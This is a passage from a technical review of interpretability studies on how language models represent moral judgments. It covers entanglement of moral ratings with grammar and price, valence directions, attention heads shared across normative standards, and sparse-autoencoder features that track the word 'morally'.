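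Two more controls would address the circularity. The first is to embed the definitions alone and measure how well they reproduce the circle. The model's directions would suggest structure beyond the definitions only if they matched the circle better. The second is to invent a theory, such as one that sorts wrongs by whether they happen at home, at work, on the road or online. The same language model could write 200 vignettes for each category under equally strict rules. If the invented categories separate as well as the moral foundations and steer the model's answers as smoothly, then neither the separation nor the smooth steering is evidence for Moral Foundations Theory.

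Researchers could also ask people who have never seen either theory to list wrongs and values, and ask a second set of people to sort these items into groups without being given category names. They could then compare directions built from those groups with both theories. This study would still depend on human labels, but not on ones supplied by the theorists.

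## Experiments that separate moral content from other kinds of good

Sentences about morality can cluster together for reasons other than their moral content. They may all express approval or disapproval, carry strong emotion or contain a word such as "morally". Several recent experiments vary these properties separately, then change something inside the model to see what affects its answers.

### Good deeds in bad grammar

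In *Value Entanglement*, Seong Hah Cho, Junyi Li and Anna Leshinskaya started with 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each, from flawless to barely readable ("I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes"), for a total of 68. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another for grammar. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people distinguished moral from grammatical quality.

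Many language models did not rate grammar independently of morality. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" (which should be "savings") on clean water for villages.

A second set of 68 sentences put an object in the background of the same 17 actions and varied its price. The kidney donor, for example, notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which can be a $25 Casio or a luxury model. Models had to rate the value of the object. These are the correlations for a few of the models tested:

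| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Grammar rating with people's grammar ratings | Price rating with morality | Price rating with real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The largest closed models were mostly free of the confusion. Across all the models, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the effect (0.03 for grammar), so the cause probably isn't that models are too small to keep the concepts separate. The study used retail prices instead of people's estimates, so the price result has no human comparison.

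A model might give low ratings to any improbable sentence, and immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be improbable. Cho and colleagues checked this with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only −0.15 with the moral ratings. Holding perplexity constant should therefore barely change the correlation between the two ratings, leaving it at about 0.47. Among sentences matched for perplexity, the correlation was still 0.40.

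Morality affected the grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected the moral ratings. The choice of sentences may explain this asymmetry, because an attack on a crowd is a far more extreme case of bad conduct than a missing plural is of bad grammar. Let $m$ be the moral quality of a sentence and $g$ its grammatical quality, and suppose that each leaks into the other rating to the same degree:

$$\text{grammar rating}=g+\tfrac18 m,\qquad \text{moral rating}=m+\tfrac18 g$$

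If $m$ varies four times as widely as $g$, the grammar rating correlates at 0.45 with morality, while the moral rating correlates at only 0.03 with grammar. These are close to Qwen's actual figures, 0.45 and 0.06. Sentences about trivial wrongs with terrible grammar would show whether grammar also influences the moral rating.

### The same confusion inside the model

For the open models, Cho's team computed directions for morality, grammar and price as differences of means, using separate sentences and objects. They then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between positions on the moral and grammar directions peaked at 0.75, at layer 21 of 28. At that layer, morality affected a sentence's position along the grammar direction more than grammatical errors did.

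This can happen even when the two directions aren't close to parallel. If the sentences again vary four times as much in morality as in grammar, a cosine of about 0.27 between the directions is enough for a correlation of 0.75. Base models showed overlaps too, so the effect doesn't require instruction tuning.

Positions on the moral and price directions were positively correlated at layer 9 (0.37) but negatively correlated at layer 17 (−0.80), where good deeds lay toward the cheap end. A single axis for everything good can't explain this change of sign.

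The result most relevant to clustering comes from commercial sentence-embedding models. Cho's team built a grammar axis for one of OpenAI's models by subtracting the embeddings of phrases such as "ungrammatical" from those of phrases such as "grammatical". The sentences' positions on this axis correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. Fitz's fairness axis, also built from short phrases, could likewise have captured something other than fairness.

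To test whether the moral direction causes the confusion, the team changed the hidden states $h$ at one layer while the model was rating sentences. For a moral direction $d$ of length 1, they used

$$h'=h-2\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

This flips a sentence's position along the direction. Removing the direction instead, by using 1 in place of 2, had not given reliable results. After the flip, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's ratings when the team flipped the direction in the middle layers. Ratings of animals' sizes, the control, did not change consistently.

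This is decent evidence that the moral direction affects judgments of other kinds of value, but the improvement is puzzling. If the direction held all the model's moral information, flipping it would make good deeds lower the price ratings as much as they had raised them, so the ratings would be no more accurate. The correlation with people's moral ratings would also become negative, but it only fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Probably much of the moral information lies along other directions, and the flipped direction roughly cancels it when the model rates prices. The study compared the effect across tasks, and flipping random directions would have been a useful further control.

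### Emotional charge

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence and by arousal, which is how calm or excited an emotion is. Models seem to represent valence more strongly than arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of vectors for six emotions, taken from models that process both images and text. In the median set, the emotions' positions on the first principal component correlated at 0.90 with human ratings of valence. This correlation exceeded 0.8 in 14 sets, while the second component's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.8 in only four. Six emotions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the pattern recurs across models and sources.

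Ordinary words give a similar result. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) placed 301 words on 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models. Three components captured 40 to 55% of the variance, and the first was mainly a contrast between good and bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that good–bad evaluation also came first in hidden states. This suggests that a set of evaluative words will vary mostly along the good–bad line. It doesn't show that good–bad is the largest contrast in the whole space, because the axes came from psychologists' rating scales, many of which are evaluative.

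Models also use valence when they make choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers added a valence direction to models' hidden states in connection with visits to a "zone", then measured how strongly the models favoured that zone. In the five models that showed the effect, adding the valence direction changed the choice more than adding other concept directions did. The effect was about the same whether the model or a character called Maya visited the zone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues also found representations of emotion in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

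A cluster based on emotion may look just like one based on approval. To separate moral judgment from both, an experiment needs to include judgments by nonmoral standards and events that are good or bad for someone without anyone acting rightly or wrongly.

### One circuit for many standards

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, made this comparison in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, one version better than the other by a particular standard. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, judged the pairs, and 227 passed:

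| Standard | Example of a pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host of a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| None (no conduct to judge) | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

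Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is", and the model predicted the next word. The score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "justified", minus that of 14 negative ones.

Liga and colleagues looked for the *attention heads* behind these verdicts. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one. For each head, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase. The change in the score is the head's effect, $e_h$, and its share of the total is

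$$\text{share}_h=\frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{h'}|}$$

The study used shares because raw effects would have classified nearly the whole model as "moral". In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger raw effect on moral pairs than on an earlier set of neutral pairs. A pilot traced this gap to differences other than moral content. When prudential and other normative pairs had the same "is morally" ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the average raw effect was almost equal for both kinds.

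The team used older moral pairs to choose ten heads per model, then tested those heads on the new ones. If the heads were specifically moral, they should have had a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. With the word "morally", the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs. The same heads contribute to negative judgments of both moral wrongs, such as mocking a child, and other mistakes, such as ruining a hedge.

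The models depend on these heads. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers, the replacement removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. When models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, replacing the ten heads had a larger effect than replacing any random set in only about half the models.

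The heads had a somewhat smaller share on phrases about things, such as the harvest. To find out why, the team added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative ones. With it, their share was about halfway between those for normative pairs and pairs about things. Language models checked the extra pairs, so these are less reliable than the rest. Still, nobody acts wrongly by losing a raffle, so the results suggest that the heads respond to what is good or bad for people in general. The OLMo study lacked a similar control, so the component that its moral directions share may also be partly general evaluation.

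The hidden states support the same conclusion. The team computed one good-minus-bad direction from moral pairs and another from the other normative pairs, and the cosine between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. In all 14 models, adding the non-moral direction to the hidden states shifted moral verdicts along with all the others.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Liga's team also examined 14 sparse autoencoders. An earlier search had found between 37 and 222 features in them that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", while many of the neutral ones ended in phrases like "is typically".

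That difference explains most of the result. When both kinds of phrase ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active on phrases about harvests and similar topics as on moral phrases, in all 14 autoencoders. Without "morally", their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the response to "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect, so the features mainly respond to the word at the position where the researchers read the hidden state.

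The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so other parts of the hidden state may still represent moral content. The result mainly shows how easily features can be mislabeled, since a researcher who saw these features activate on prompts about theft and torture could have called them moral concepts.

Probes can fail in the same way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) points out that if two sentences differ in one morally loaded word, a probe can separate them by vocabulary alone. It therefore uses 200 pairs without strongly moral words, in which the motive, the consequences or the roles of the people involved determine whether an act is wrong. A probe can still rely on a single changed word if the same change appears in both training and test pairs.

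Clustering results are most likely to mislead when a study mixes moral and neutral sentences. If only the moral sentences contain words like "unjust" and "cruel", two clean clusters may reflect only a difference in vocabulary.

### The moral category is still there

Liga's team also had the models complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, with five example sentences to show the possible answers. The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. The earlier results therefore don't mean that the models treat morality, etiquette and prudence as the same thing.

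Hidden states contain information about the standard even when the prompt doesn't name one. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten located heads with a median accuracy of 83%. It did equally well with ten random heads, so the information is widely available outside the evaluation circuit.

The team also tested whether the category affects the verdict in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a *Jacobian lens*, a linear approximation of a model's later layers, to find the direction that makes words such as "morality" more likely as the next word. They then removed this direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard. Moral verdicts became 2 to 11% weaker in seven of the eight models, and other verdicts weakened less or not at all. Fitting to the test pairs can't explain this effect, because the direction came from the category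 words and not from those pairs.

Moral phrases also tend to be about different subjects than phrases about taste or evidence, so the apparent moral category might only reflect topic. The team tested this with 23 sets of twins, which are phrases that share a scene but differ in whether someone else is put at risk. For example, one twin is driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so it had learned more than a list of topics. However, the neurons that best distinguished moral pairs from the others affected verdicts on both twins about equally. Those neurons seem to respond more to the kind of harm than to who suffers it.

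### Which contrast a tree will show

These results help explain how a category can affect a model's answers and still be invisible in a dendrogram. Take four phrases and give each hidden state just two coordinates, with invented values:

| Phrase | Evaluation ($E$) | Moral category ($C$) |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting a child | 3 | 2 |
| Mocking a child | −3 | 2 |
| Greeting the host | 3 | 0 |
| Avoiding the host | −3 | 0 |

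The squared distance is 4 between comforting and greeting and 36 between comforting and mocking, so Ward's method puts the two good acts on one branch and the two bad acts on the other. The moral category accounts for only 10% of the variance.

Now suppose the model's verdict is

$$\text{verdict}=E\left(1+\frac{C}{40}\right)$$

The verdicts on comforting and mocking differ by 6.3, and those on greeting and avoiding by 6. Setting $C$ to zero reduces the first difference to 6, a drop of about 5%, and leaves the second unchanged. Roughly the same thing happened in seven of the eight models. Replacing 40 with 4 would make the category ten times as important to the verdict without moving any of the four points. Clustering uses only the points, so it can't detect this change.

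In real data, the leading contrast depends on which items the researcher includes. If the list mixes virtues and vices, or good and bad acts, the leading contrast is most likely evaluation. If every item describes a wrong, evaluation varies much less, and the leading contrast is probably topic or setting. Topic or setting may also be the leading contrast for long sentences, since Moghadasi found that sentiment accounts for only a small share of the variance in text embeddings.

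Researchers could estimate a good–bad direction from pairs of non-moral words, subtract it from the embeddings and cluster again. If moral foundations appear only after the subtraction, the good–bad contrast was probably hiding them. Whitening would also weaken a dominant contrast, but it rescales every direction, not just the good–bad one. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening lowered the match between embeddings and people's ratings of words by about 20%.

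### What the interventions leave open

The evidence for functional structure is strongest for general evaluation, because removing the attention heads tied to it weakens many kinds of judgment and adding its direction shifts them. The moral category also passes the test, though the effect is small in small models. Neither result shows that moral concepts form a tree. Liga and colleagues wrote moral pairs about harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, but their main tests treat them all as one category.

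It isn't clear that morality forms a separate branch among the standards. Liga's team counted the autoencoder features that distinguish moral pairs from the other normative pairs, and did the same for some of the other standards. When the prompt contained "morally", morality had the most such features in 12 of the 14 autoencoders. Without the word, it had the most in only three. In a tree built from these features, morality might have its own branch with one prompt and be mixed in with etiquette and prudence with another.

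The method for studying heads could also test the branches inside morality. Researchers would choose heads on pairs about care, then compare their shares on pairs about fairness and loyalty. If the individualizing group is real in the functional sense, the share should be larger for fairness. They would also need to choose heads on pairs about loyalty and check that the share is larger for authority than for fairness. Heads chosen on any set of pairs tend to do well on similar pairs, and the similarity may only be that both sets mention strangers or bosses.

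Yu's study did not test whether steering a model along one moral foundation changes its scores on the others. Researchers running that test would need to check that the steering is strong enough. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's experiments, steering was about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion-parameter one, so finding no effect in a large model might only mean that the push was too small. Researchers would also have to remove the general evaluation direction first, because otherwise a push toward care could raise every foundation's score.
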